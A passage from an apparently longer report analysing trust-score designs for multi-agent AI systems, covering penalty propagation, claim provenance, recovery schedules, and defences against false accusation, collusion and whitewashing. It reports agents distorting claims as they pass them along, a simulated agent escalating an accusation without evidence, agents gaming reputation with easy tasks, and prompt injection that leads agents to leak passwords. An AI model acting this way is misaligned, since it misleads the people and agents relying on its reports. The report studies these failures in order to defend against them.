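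A penalty can also pass back to agents that recommended the one at fault. RepuLink, which Wu and Konstantinidis (2026) present in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, does this in networks whose members both endorse one another and rate their dealings. An endorsement is a standing statement about an agent's integrity that the endorser chose to make and can withdraw, whereas an agent that forwards a message has only handled that one message.

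If a system treated every forwarded message as an endorsement, the researcher could create liabilities for the writer just by sending it work. *Why isn't trust transitive?* argues against accepting closely related arrangements, in which one party can add to another's trust assumptions without its consent.

RepuLink first turns the negative feedback n about an agent into a signal between 0 and 1:

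s = 1 − e^(−β × n)

The constant β sets how quickly complaints count. Each endorser then pays for the agents it endorsed, for the agents those endorsed, and so on:

penalty = γ × A(1) + γ² × A(2) + γ³ × A(3) + …

A(k) is the average signal among the agents k endorsements away, weighted by the strength of the endorsements. Suppose agent X endorses only agent Y, Y endorses only agent Z, and Z has a signal of 0.8. If γ is 0.5, Y is penalized 0.4 and X is penalized 0.2. RepuLink also rewards endorsers of well-rated agents with a similar formula.

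The most that one endorser can pay follows from the averages. Each endorser's weights add up to one, so no average can exceed the largest possible signal, which is 1. The penalty is therefore at most

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

That limit is 1 when γ is 0.5 and 4 when γ is 0.8. Both values are too large, relative to the scores themselves, to be a firm limit. RepuLink sets negative reputations to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one across the whole network, so a limit of 1 would equal the reputation of the entire network. Among 5,881 members, the average reputation is 0.00017.

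Even a small complaint leads to a penalty larger than most endorsers' entire reputation. For example, if β is 0.1, one point of negative feedback gives a signal of 0.095. An agent whose only endorsement went to the member with that complaint then faces a penalty of at least 0.048, or 280 times the average reputation, unless rewards offset it. The formal limit never takes effect. Reputation stops falling only at zero, so an endorser can lose all of it.

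The order of RepuLink's steps can also penalise members who had nothing to do with the fault. RepuLink subtracts the penalties, then recalculates each member's reputation from the adjusted reputations of those who rate or endorse that member, and only then applies the floor. A large negative value can therefore lower the reputations of members whom the penalised endorser had rated well. The feedback n also accumulates over an agent's whole history, and the system deducts the penalty at every update, so an endorser can be penalised repeatedly for one old complaint while its endorsement stands.

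A designer could avoid the problem of scale by deducting a fraction of the endorser's current reputation, up to, say, 20 per cent. The designer would also need a rule to count each complaint only once.

Wu and Konstantinidis tested RepuLink on ratings from two bitcoin trading markets, Bitcoin OTC (5,881 members) and Bitcoin Alpha (3,783 members). Neither data set included endorsements, so they simulated endorsements with links from Epinions, a consumer review site whose users could list the people they trusted. They compared RepuLink with five other methods, including PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, and EigenTrust, a reputation method for file-sharing networks. The table shows how likely each method was to rank a randomly chosen high-reputation member above a randomly chosen low-reputation one. A random ranking would score 0.5.

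| Data | RepuLink | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin OTC, ratings only | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Bitcoin OTC, ratings and endorsements | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Bitcoin Alpha, ratings only | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Bitcoin Alpha, ratings and endorsements | 0.85 | 0.77 |

RepuLink did best throughout, but this is weak evidence about the effect of its penalties. It already led by 8 and 10 points in the tests with ratings only, where there were no endorsements to carry a penalty, and adding endorsements did not widen the gap. For the tests with endorsements, the researchers computed the "true" reputations from ratings and endorsement counts, so a good result means that RepuLink agreed with another score, not that it found cheats.

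They examined the penalties separately by switching them on and off, but reported only how the rankings changed, not whether the rankings became more accurate. Penalties alone left most members close to their old rank, while rewards changed ranks across the whole network.

A small simulation with seven members shows the mechanism's effect most clearly. Three of them received positive ratings for 60 per cent of their own dealings. One of the three endorsed a well-behaved member and rose to about 0.87 on a display scale where everyone started at 0.8. Another endorsed a misbehaving member and fell to about 0.60. The gap may help somebody decide whose recommendations to follow, but it is misleading when deciding whom to give work to, because the two did equally good work. Separate scores for work and for recommendations would serve both purposes.

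### Records of where a claim came from

Blame for passing on a fault is easier to assign when each claim has a record of its history. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested such a record in chains of five agents. They used claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted, and asked each agent to write a concise, verified summary for the next. No agent received new evidence, so none could verify the claims.

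In half the test conditions, an agent saw only the previous agent's text. In the others, it also received a record of the claim's source, evidence, support status and route so far, and had to return the claim and these details in a fixed format. The table gives the results after the fifth agent. A statement is unsupported if neither the original claim nor the evidence backs it up.

| Chain | Meaning unchanged, text only | Meaning unchanged, with record | Unsupported statements, text only | Unsupported statements, with record |
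|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model five times (average of five models) | 63% | 97% | 31% | 2% |
| Five different models | 31% | 96% | 59% | 3% |

The text-only results suggest that agents asked to summarise often do more than pass a claim on. In the mixed chain, 29 per cent of the final outputs kept the claim but added to it, and 21 per cent contradicted it. The damage was also very uneven. The share with unchanged meaning was still 79 per cent after the third agent, then fell to 42 per cent after the fourth, which ran on Mistral 7B. A rule based on distance from the start would have charged the fourth agent less than the second, although it probably introduced far more of the errors. (Since the order of the models never varied, the experiment can't show how much of this was due to Mistral and how much to its place in the chain.)

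The record helps to separate producers from forwarders because each version of a claim can be compared with the one before. If the claim already reads "40 per cent" when it leaves the researcher, the researcher produced the figure. The summariser added the word "record" if it first appears in the summariser's version. The record also affects what forwarders could have known. If the source passage with the figure 4 had been passed on with the claim, the summariser and the writer could have seen the mismatch and would have had much less excuse for forwarding the claim.

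Cao and Dou did not use the record to assign blame or adjust trust scores, and their framework neither verifies claims nor stops them. The experiment did not test the history and the fixed format separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the history. The fixed format may have contributed by encouraging agents to copy the claim instead of rewriting it.

Agents can also damage the record. In the mixed chain, the Mistral agent returned all the details correctly in only 64.6 per cent of cases. Losing a source is itself a fault and should count against the agent that lost it, but it is not evidence that the agent invented the claim. Combining the record with signed messages, as in Laws and colleagues' trace, would make later changes visible.

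### Dividing one penalty among four agents

Suppose the system sets the total penalty for the false sales figure at 0.1 and has proof of what happened. It could divide the penalty equally, halve the share at each step away from the researcher (in the ratio 8:4:2:1), or divide it according to each agent's chance of preventing the error. For the last rule, assume that the researcher would certainly have avoided the error with proper care, that a careful checker would have found it half the time, and that the summariser and the writer had no way of knowing. The researcher would then receive two-thirds of the penalty, the checker one-third, and the other two agents none.

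| Rule | Researcher | Summariser | Checker | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Half as much at each step | 0.053 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Chance of preventing the error | 0.067 | 0 | 0.033 | 0 |

If all four agents start at 0.92 and the writer needs 0.9 to publish, equal shares lower the writer's score to 0.895 and stop it from publishing. It could still publish under the other two rules. Equal shares also can't show which agent is causing the faults, because in a fixed chain all four agents will always have the same record.

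Halving the share of blame at each step puts most of it on the researcher, but gives the summariser twice as much as the checker. That is hard to defend when the checker was the only forwarder whose job was to find the error. The rule suits a system that has data only on the order of the agents.

Dividing blame according to each agent's chance of preventing the fault reflects responsibility most closely, but it needs the most information. Somebody has to know which agents could open the source and estimate how often a careful check would succeed. The designer can measure that success rate by planting known errors in test reports. If the checker saw only the summary, its share drops to zero and the researcher bears the whole 0.1.

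Because the total penalty is fixed, this last rule reduces one agent's penalty when others take more of the blame. Suppose the source passage had accompanied the claim, and each of the three forwarders would have had a 50% chance of noticing the mismatch. The ratio becomes 2:1:1:1, and the researcher's penalty falls from 0.067 to 0.04, although its mistake is the same. An operator could exploit this by sending false claims through a series of careless forwarders.

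Penalizing the producer separately solves the problem. The researcher would lose the full 0.1 however many agents missed its error, and the agents that could have caught it would share a second penalty of, say, 0.05. The total penalty would then be at most 0.15 in a chain of any length.

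## How does an agent regain trust?

A lowered trust score can rise again as time passes or the agent does more tasks, or because someone has found and fixed the cause of the fault. Most designs use time or task counts, which requires no investigation but treats repaired and unrepaired agents alike.

### Forgetting at two speeds

Forgetting gives old evidence less weight than new evidence. A beta score can include it by shrinking both counts by a factor φ before adding the latest result:

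r(new) = φ × r + x

s(new) = φ × s + (1 − x)

As before, r counts good results, s counts bad ones, and x is 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one. A result that is k tasks old has a weight of φ^k. The half-life h is the number of tasks after which that weight has fallen to one half:

h = ln 2 / ln(1/φ)

A φ of about 0.933 gives a half-life of 10 tasks, and one of about 0.986 gives 50. The table shows the case of an agent that commits one fault after a long record without any. In the last row, the agent then commits one fault in every 40 tasks.

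| | Half-life of 10 tasks | Half-life of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the fault | 0.941 | 0.987 |
| Score after the fault | 0.882 | 0.973 |
| Good results needed to undo nine-tenths of the drop | 34 | 167 |
| Gap to a spotless agent just before the next fault | 0.004 | 0.018 |

If old results never lose weight, an agent with 1,000 good results would need 1,001 more to regain its old score after one fault. Discounting old results quickly makes the drop deeper but much shorter. This helps an honest agent that had an accident, but it also helps one that misbehaves at intervals, because its score almost recovers before each new fault. The average gap over the whole cycle is a little over 0.02 at either half-life, so a designer who also keeps a long-run average will still see the pattern.

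Sharma and colleagues measure a fault's age in time instead of tasks. In their scheme for network tools, each anomaly adds a penalty of 100 × e^(−t/λ), which has a half-life of 0.69λ, and the system caps the sum at 100. Their example gives the penalty a weight of 0.2, so one anomaly lowers the tool's score by 20 points at first and by 10 after one half-life. Four anomalies at once also lower the score by 20 points, but the penalty stays at that level for two half-lives before it starts to shrink. The cap limits the size of the total penalty, but more faults at once still make it last longer. However, the penalty fades whether or not the tool does any work, so an idle tool's score recovers as fast as the score of a tool that works without faults.

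### Route flap damping

Internet routers have used fading penalties since the 1990s. A route, which is a path to a block of internet addresses, "flaps" when it repeatedly disappears and comes back. Each change makes other routers recalculate their paths. In 1998, Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan described a remedy called route flap damping in RFC 2439, an internet protocol specification.

A router keeps a penalty for each route, which rises each time the route flaps and then decays exponentially. When the penalty exceeds a suppression threshold, the router stops using the route. It uses the route again once the penalty falls below a lower reuse threshold, or after a maximum time. Common defaults added 1,000 points for a withdrawal and 500 for a changed path, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The suppression threshold was 2,000 points, the reuse threshold was 750, and the maximum time was 60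 minutes.

Three withdrawals in quick succession bring the penalty to almost 3,000. The penalty then takes two half-lives, or 30 minutes, to fall to 750. The gap between the two thresholds stops a route with a penalty near 2,000 from switching in and out of use every few minutes.

In 2002, Mao, Govindan, Varghese and Katz showed that damping also penalised otherwise stable routes. A route that disappeared once and came back could stay suppressed for up to an hour. This happened because routers respond to a withdrawal by trying one alternative path after another, announcing each to their neighbours, before marking the destination unreachable. A distant router might receive four changed paths, at 500 points each, and then a withdrawal, at 1,000 points, for a total of 3,000 points from a single event. Well-connected networks have more alternative paths, so they could receive larger penalties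 for the same event.

The routers were counting multiple signals of one fault as separate faults. A trust system would make the same mistake if it penalised the researcher once for each report that repeated its false figure. In 2006, the routing working group of RIPE, a forum of European network operators, advised against using damping at all.

Pelsser, Bush and colleagues made the method usable again in RFC 7196 (2014) by changing its settings. They recommended a suppression threshold of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators, and a penalty ceiling of at least 50,000. The higher ceiling was necessary because the 60-minute maximum in the old settings capped the penalty at 750 × 2⁴ = 12,000, so no penalty could have exceeded the cautious threshold.

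With the threshold at 6,000, the single event worth 3,000 points no longer triggers suppression, but more bad routes also avoid it. If a route disappears every five minutes, its penalty levels off at about 4,850, enough for suppression under the old threshold but not the new one. The half-life could stay the same because the main problem was that too little evidence triggered suppression, not that recovery took too long.

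### When agents remember too much

Agents built on language models can also read the history, and it affects how they treat one another. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two or three copies of the same model play games in which each player can gain by exploiting the others but all do better by cooperating. The copies played for up to 500 rounds and were told there was a high chance, such as 99 per cent, that another round would follow. Each could see the moves from a fixed number of past rounds, between 0 and 80. The researchers ran every combination of seven models, four games and nine history lengths three times.

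The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves for four of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Game and model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| Trust game, Gemma 3 12B | 1.4 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| Public goods, Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |

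Liu and colleagues concluded that longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations. Some declines were slight (Mistral 7B fell from 37.8 to 34.8 per cent in the trust game), but others were as steep as those in the first three rows. Having no history was often even worse, because an agent that can't see what its partner did has no way to reward or punish it.

The researchers tested whether the length of the history or its content reduced cooperation. They kept 80 rounds in view in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, though less when more of the real history remained. In another test, they paired an agent that saw 80 rounds with one that saw only two. With Llama 4 Scout in the trust game, the agent with the longer memory cooperated 28 percentage points less often than its partner.

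Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B, in the game where reasoning affected it most, cooperated in 6.9 per cent of rounds when it had to reason before each move and in every round when it didn't. Training Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning raised its cooperation with 80 rounds in view by between 14.7 and 79.3 points, depending on the game. However, 98 per cent of the candidate examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate whatever its partner does.

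This evidence bears only indirectly on trust scores. The agents saw raw moves and no scores, nobody penalised them for faulty work, and all seven models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, it is a reason for designers to keep the full record for auditors and show working agents only a current score and a few recent results. Inventing good records, as in the experiment, would be dangerous outside a laboratory because it would also hide the history of agents that really do cheat.

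### Restriction and return in stages

A system can also restore an agent's permissions step by step. Sharma and colleagues give each tool one of several states, four of which matter for recovery. The table shows their default settings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| State | What the tool may do | How it gets there | How it moves up one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Everything | – | – |
| Monitored | Everything, under closer observation | Score below 70 | 14 days without an anomaly and a score of at least 80 |
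| Restricted | Read only | Score below 50 after at least 24 hours in the monitored state | Successful re-verification, an operator's approval and a score of at least 70 |
| Revoked | Nothing | Score below 20 after at least 4 hours in the restricted state | An operator's approval and proof that the root cause has been addressed |

Like the two thresholds in route flap damping, the gap between 70 and 80 prevents a tool from moving back and forth.

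Sharma and colleagues prove that a restricted or revoked tool must pass through the monitored state before it can return to full trust. They list every permitted move and check that none leads directly from either state to the trusted one. The proof guarantees the order of the states but not how long a tool spends in each. If automatic recovery is on and an operator changes the thresholds, the system can move a restricted tool through the monitored state to full trust in a single pass, with no time spent under monitoring.

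Tools must also pass through every state on the way down. It therefore takes at least 28 hours to revoke a trusted tool, which can still change the network's settings for the first 24. This delay protects tools from false alarms, but it is far too long if an attacker has taken control of one.

Wrongly restricted tools also face a long wait to regain full operation. Sharma and colleagues write that such a tool resumes full operation at the next clean evaluation, but their own default rules require an operator's approval and then 14 clean days. Nearly a third of the tools that their spreading penalties restricted had nothing wrong with them. Each simulated run covered only 72 hours, too short for any tool to return to full operation at the default settings, so the simulation can't show how well recovery works.

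Fourteen days without an error may also be weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If the researcher agent writes one report a day, with one figure in each, and still gets 10 per cent of its figures wrong, it has a 23 per cent chance of passing. It would take 29 clean reports to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and 299 to rule out an error rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence. A probation period should therefore require a number of checked tasks as well as a number of days.

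*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes "graduated authority". Agents with little trust face mandatory oversight and limits on the value of each transaction, while agents with a high reputation work with little intervention. An agent with a good enough reputation can hold standing permissions for routine, easily reversed work, but for high-stakes work it receives access only for the task at hand, with a person's approval if necessary.

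Unlike the Ericsson design, the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues includes an immediate stop. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious, the system cancels its access rights at once, along the whole chain of delegation. To prevent overreaction, they suggest damping changes in reputation and making agents wait before bidding for work again. They give no results for these measures. The immediate stop could be a temporary suspension, after which the agent returns more slowly through stages of supervised work.

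Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Graduated authority can have the same effect, because an agent on probation gets only such tasks. If the research agent spends its probation copying single figures from short articles, thirty good results are weak evidence that it can read a complicated table. The probation has to include tasks like the one it failed, with somebody checking every result before anyone relies on it.

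### Lasting damage

Some designs make a fault leave a lasting mark. Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, modelled trust between organisations that cooperate and compete at the same time. Their model has two variables between 0 and 1, current trust T and reputation damage R. With c for conduct, from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best, and typical settings, trust changes in each period as follows:

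good conduct: T rises by 0.10 × c × (1 − T) × (1 − R)

bad conduct: T falls by 0.30 × |c| × T × (1 + 0.5 × D)

D is how much one party depends on the other, so the same breach reduces trust more when the injured party depends heavily on the offender. Bad conduct also increases R by 0.60 × |c| × (1 − R), and R then decays by 3 per cent per period.

If trust starts at 0.8, with no dependence and no earlier reputation damage, the worst possible breach by one party lowers it to 0.56 and raises reputation damage (R) to 0.6. Even with perfect conduct from then on, trust takes 16 periods to return to 0.8, compared with 8 without the reputation damage.

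In Pant and Yu's equation, the term 1 − R only slows the recovery of trust, though they describe it as a ceiling that prevents full recovery. As long as R is below 1, good conduct keeps raising trust towards 1. Their own results confirm this. Across 78,125 combinations of settings, trust had typically reached 111 per cent of its level before the breach after 35 periods of cooperation. This doesn't fit the maximum recovery of 54 per cent they give elsewhere.

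A true ceiling would keep trust from exceeding 1 − R. In the example, trust could not exceed 0.4 just after the breach and could not return to 0.8 for 37 periods. Even that ceiling would be temporary, because R fades.

Pant and Yu's model is also weak evidence that trust should fall three times as fast as it grows. They report a typical ratio of 3.0 across their simulations, but they calculate it by dividing one setting they chose by the other. They cite earlier research on human trust to support the ratio, and their model matched 49 of 60 points when they compared it with the history of the Renault–Nissan alliance. Neither the research nor the comparison shows how quickly an AI agent's reliability changes after a fault.

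Permanent marks are hard to justify when blame can be mistaken. If a system wrongly penalises an honest agent once in every 200 tasks on average, fewer than one honest agent in 100 will get through 1,000 tasks without a mark. Among experienced agents, the mark will then no longer distinguish good from bad. Permanent marks would also give operators a reason to bring back a marked agent under a new name.

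A permanent restriction makes more sense when the evidence proves a deliberate act beyond reasonable doubt, a repeat would do great harm, and later good conduct would be easy to fake. An operator that signed two conflicting messages to steal money is a good candidate for permanent exclusion from payments. For most other faults, the system can keep the entry in its log permanently but let its effect on the score expire, so that auditors can still notice if the same fault returns after a year.

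### What counts as repair

Sharma and colleagues keep a revoked tool revoked until somebody has addressed the root cause. This is a sensible rule because an agent that misreads every table of a certain kind won't improve just by waiting. After repeated revocations, they also lengthen the minimum observation period from 7 days to 14, then 28, and at most 56.

How to address the cause depends on what went wrong. An incompetent agent may need a better model or clearer instructions. Starting a fresh copy of the same model, as DynaTrust does with isolated agents, removes only what an attacker planted in the old copy's memory.

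If a malicious instruction on a web page caused the fault, somebody has to remove the instruction from everything the agent can still read, including its own notes, and replace any passwords the agent may have revealed. If a person gave the malicious instruction, repairing the agent does not address the cause. Tomašev and colleagues want audits to distinguish an agent's failure from a malicious order, so that an agent that merely carried out the order does not lose reputation. They also expect agents to question or refuse such orders, so an agent that obeyed an obviously harmful one would still bear some blame.

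To check that a repair worked, an agent that misread a table should be retested on new tables of the same kind, since repeating the original would show only that it can now read that one. The new tables should be mixed with ordinary work so that the test isn't obvious to the agent. The retest should also cover tasks the agent used to do well, because a new model version may read tables correctly but be worse at finding sources.

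For the same reason, the old record may no longer describe the changed agent. If a malicious instruction was removed, the system can leave out the results from the period of compromise. If the model was replaced, it is unclear how relevant the old results still are, so a designer can keep a fraction of the old evidence. The researcher now has 18 good results and two bad ones, which give a beta score of 0.864. If a quarter of that record carries over to the new model, the score starts at 0.786. Three faults in a row would then lower it to 0.55, compared with 0.76 if the whole record had carried over, so the system would detect a bad update much sooner. The right fraction depends on how similarly the two versions perform, which the designer can measure by giving both the same tasks.

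Treating a replacement agent as new can be too generous. In the Ericsson design, a newly registered tool begins with a score of 100 and can reach full trust after 7 days if it has had fewer than two anomalies. A monitored tool needs 14 clean days to recover. If a supplier can register a new version as a new tool, replacing a suspect tool is quicker than waiting for it to recover, even if nobody has fixed the fault.

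If a penalty turns out to be mistaken, the system should delete it and recalculate the score as if it had never been applied, without requiring repair or probation. It should also reverse any penalties passed on to other agents and restore any permissions they lost as a result. This requires a record that lists each penalty separately, with the finding behind it, because a single running score doesn't show how much of a drop came from the mistaken penalty.

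## How can agents escape penalties or have them imposed on others?

A trust score can be no more accurate than the results it counts. An agent or its operator can exploit the score without doing better work, by falsely accusing a rival, trading praise with accomplices, returning under a new name, or using a good record as cover for misconduct.

### Accusations without evidence

An accusation can become more serious without new evidence. Cognizant's *Trick, Treat, or Trust?* (2026) describes a simulated Halloween village with 16 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent, playing a clergyman, kept a public log of visitors. It logged another agent, playing a mummy who asked for candy, as suspicious. The entry soon read "confirmed deceiver", though Cognizant reports no deception that would justify the change. When the mummy began to speak more plainly, the clergyman took this as further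 manipulation.

The mummy then posted an account of the candy it had received, and the clergyman publicly withdrew the charge. A third agent still listed the mummy as refused, even though its own memory recorded that it had given the mummy a candy. This was a single run with one model, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

An evidence-driven system would not have penalised the mummy, because the log contained no finding that anyone could check. The accusation that persisted after it was withdrawn is another reason to record the finding behind each penalty, so that a withdrawal takes effect in every score. The village's residents could also rewrite the log, and one improved her own entry. Signed traces would show who made each change.

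### Discounting a witness by its past accuracy

A witness often reports on its own dealings, which nobody else saw. The receiver can still check whether the witness's earlier reports matched what happened later. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) builds this check into a trust model. For example, if another agent tells the writer that the researcher gave it 2 good results and 18 bad ones, the writer can check how well that agent's earlier reports held up.

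1. The writer converts the report into a beta score, here 3/22, or 0.136.
2. It looks up the witness's earlier reports in the same range, from 0 to 0.2, about any agent. It then counts the good and bad results it had itself when it later dealt with those agents.
3. These counts give a second beta distribution. The share of it that lies between 0 and 0.2, called ρ, is the estimated probability that the new report is accurate.
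4. The writer moves the report towards a state of no information, in which every success rate is equally likely:

adjusted mean = 0.5 + ρ × (reported mean − 0.5)

adjusted standard deviation = 0.289 + ρ × (reported standard deviation − 0.289)

5. It converts the adjusted values back into numbers of good and bad results and adds them to its own.

The table shows the effect if the writer's own record of the researcher is 18 good results and two bad ones, which gives a score of 0.864.

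| Writer's own results after similar reports from this witness | ρ | Weight of the 20 reported results | Researcher's new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.837 |
| 1 good, 9 bad | 0.68 | 6.5 | 0.708 |
| 9 good, 1 bad | 0.00 | 0 | 0.864 |
| No discounting | – | 20 | 0.500 |

An unknown accuser therefore does little harm, and one that has often been wrong does none. A witness also can't gain influence by inventing dealings. An unknown witness's report of 5,000 good results and 5,000 bad ones counts as about 1.6 results. Because the ranges are separate, a witness that has accurately praised good agents gains no credibility for its accusations.

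Teacy and colleagues tested the model in a simulated market with 101 sellers and 20 witnesses. Lying witnesses reported the opposite of the truth, such as a success rate of 0.1 when it was 0.9. The reports still improved a buyer's estimates when half of the witnesses lied. When all of them lied, the estimates were worse than a constant guess of 0.5, though they improved as the buyer gained experience with the witnesses.

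That learning takes time. With half of the witnesses lying and only 10 earlier dealings per witness, buyers who combined reports with their own experience did worse for a while than buyers who ignored the reports. With 20 dealings, the problem disappeared. The method also assumes that an agent treats everybody alike. If the researcher works carefully for the writer and carelessly for others, an honest witness will look like a liar.

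### Filtering out ratings that don't fit

Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska developed a filter in 2004 that needs no history of the witnesses. It computes a score from all the ratings and compares it with a beta distribution based on each witness's own ratings. If the score lies outside the middle part of a witness's distribution, for example below the 1st percentile or above the 99th, the filter drops that witness. It then recalculates the score and repeats the check until it drops no more witnesses.

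If four witnesses each report 18 good results and two bad ones, and a fifth reports two good and 18 bad, the overall score is 0.735. The fifth witness's range ends at about 0.34, below the overall score, so the filter drops that report and the score rises to 0.890. But if four of the five witnesses falsely report two good results and 18 bad ones, the filter drops the honest report and the score falls to 0.110.

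The filter therefore needs a clear majority of fair witnesses. Teacy and colleagues point out that there may be none when nobody has yet dealt with an agent, because only those with a reason to lie will offer an opinion about it. Copies of one model can also form a false majority without colluding, by making the same mistake. In the simulated market, the filter beat TRAVOS only when all the witnesses were inaccurate but not dishonest and the buyer had fewer than ten dealings with each. Dropping the most unusual ratings works well there because random errors tend to cancel out.

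### Giving second-hand reports less weight

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted these ideas to agents built on language models. In its system, RAPS, each agent keeps three beta scores for every agent it deals with: one for its direct experience, one for the other agent's reliability as a witness, and one for overall reputation. An auditing model judges each incoming message. The scores measure misconduct, so 1 is the worst value. Old evidence gradually loses weight.

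Before using a witness report, an agent compares it with its own view:

deviation = |witness's score − own overall score| / √(sum of the two variances)

If the deviation is below a set tolerance, the agent accepts the report, multiplies the witness's counts by a factor ω between 0 and 1, and adds them to its own. With ω at 0.1, a report based on 20 results adds about two.

The comparison protects agents with a record much better than newcomers. If the writer has seen 18 good results and two bad ones from the researcher, a report of two good results and 18 bad ones has a deviation of about 7. For an agent the writer has never dealt with, the deviation can't exceed 1.73, because the writer's starting score is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.289. With a tolerance of 2, every accusation against a newcomer would pass.

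Li, Zhang and colleagues' formula can let second-hand evidence outweigh direct experience, although they write that such evidence can modulate direct experience but not overwhelm it. If ten witnesses each add two results, they outweigh the single result that the writer has just observed. Each witness also passes on its whole current record whenever an agent asks, so the same old results can count several times. Limiting the total weight of second-hand evidence, for example to half the weight of direct experience, would be a firmer safeguard.

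The published rule also accepts reports from any witness whose reliability score is above a threshold. This looks like a slip, because the score rises each time a report fails the comparison, so the rule as printed would favour the least reliable witnesses. The inequality presumably needs reversing.

The main test of RAPS used hostile agents that gave misleading reasoning, and compared results with and without the whole reputation system. It therefore doesn't show how well this particular defence stops false accusations.

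### Groups that praise one another

EigenTrust, designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to ratings from agents that are themselves well rated. An agent's reputation r(i) depends on the share of its trust, t(i,j), that each other agent j gives it:

r(i) = α × [sum over all j of t(i,j) × r(j)] + (1 − α) × v(i)

The term v(i) is zero for every agent except a few that the designer has declared trustworthy in advance, known as pre-trusted peers.

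These peers matter most when a group colludes. Suppose two agents give all their trust to each other, while the honest agents give them a share ε of theirs. By the formula, the pair's combined share of all reputation is

αε / (1 − α + αε)

Without pre-trusted peers, α, the weight on agents' ratings of each other, is 1. The pair then gets all the reputation, because it receives trust and never passes any on to other agents. If honest agents give the pair 5 per cent of their trust, its share of reputation falls to 22 per cent when α is 0.85 and to 5 per cent when α is 0.5. If they give it no trust, its reputation is zero for any α below 1.

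The designer has to know in advance which agents to trust, and those agents gain reputation whether or not they work well. Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) describe a further problem in *Using Trust and Reputation for Detecting Groups of Colluded Agents*. When several groups collude separately, both the colluders and honest agents that are not very good end up with low reputations, so a system that flags every agent with a low reputation will also flag the honest ones.

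Their correction looks for groups before it looks for culprits. It measures the similarity of two agents from the ratings a and b that they give each other:

similarity = (a + b) / [2 × (0.1 + |a − b|)]

The value is high when both ratings are high and nearly equal. A clustering method sorts the agents into groups by similarity. The system then removes every group whose average reputation is at or below a threshold, recalculates all reputations without those groups, and repeats the process.

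Their example of eight agents shows why repeating the removal step matters. The four pairs have average reputations of 0.20, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.12, and the threshold is 0.11, so the system removes the third pair. That pair had rated the second pair 0.95. Without those ratings, the second pair falls to 0.10 and the system removes it too, while the honest fourth pair, which also started at 0.12, rises to 0.14.

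In simulations with 10,000 agents, a quarter of them colluding, 97 per cent of the agents flagged by the new method were colluders, compared with 77 per cent for the older method, the researchers' own variant of EigenTrust. When there were fewer colluders, up to 85 per cent of the agents flagged by the older method were honest. Both methods found nearly all the colluders, but the new one took about 1,700 seconds, compared with just over 100 for the older one.

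The correction still depends on human choices. An administrator sets the threshold, and Cotronei and colleagues chose the number of groups by trying several values and keeping the one with the best results. That isn't possible in a live system, where the colluders are unknown. Two honest specialists could also look like a colluding pair if they rate each other highly and few others value their work.

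### Returning under a new name

If an agent can get a new identity for free, its operator can drop any score lower than a newcomer's and start again. This is called whitewashing. The beta system gives newcomers a score of 0.5, so lowering an agent's score below 0.5 has no further effect on a dishonest operator. DynaTrust, SuperLocalMemory and Ericsson's scheme for network tools all start newcomers at the top of the scale, so an operator with free identities could escape every penalty in those systems.

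The remedy is to treat newcomers worse. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that a large degree of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with established reputations. They modelled a large population of players who meet at random, have finite lives, can change their identities, and occasionally make mistakes. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium in this game can sustain significantly more cooperation than the one with dues. (In an equilibrium, no player would gain by changing strategy alone.)

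Preventing operators from escaping penalties under new identities makes entry more expensive for honest newcomers. In the earlier deterrence example, an operator who gained £100 from a false figure and faced a 25 per cent chance of a penalty had to lose more than £400 each time. Suppose a new identity costs £50 and a newcomer earns £150 less than an established agent before it catches up. No penalty can then cost the operator more than £200, because it can start again for that amount. To deter the false figure, the designer has to raise the combined cost of entry above £400, which every honest newcomer must also pay.

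Refunding an operator's deposit after a period of good conduct would reduce this burden, because an honest newcomer would lose only the temporary use of the money. A system can also verify operators' identities and tie each agent to its operator. If operators want privacy, standard encryption can give them free pseudonyms that they can't replace. A company that runs all its own agents hardly has this problem, because it assigns the identities itself.

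An operator can also run many identities, known as a Sybil attack, to supply false witnesses or mutual praise. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation formula can rule out profitable Sybil attacks if it treats all identities alike. A system with pre-trusted peers doesn't treat all identities alike, but this alone doesn't make it safe. Designers try to make each extra identity harder to create or limit its influence.

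### Spending a good record

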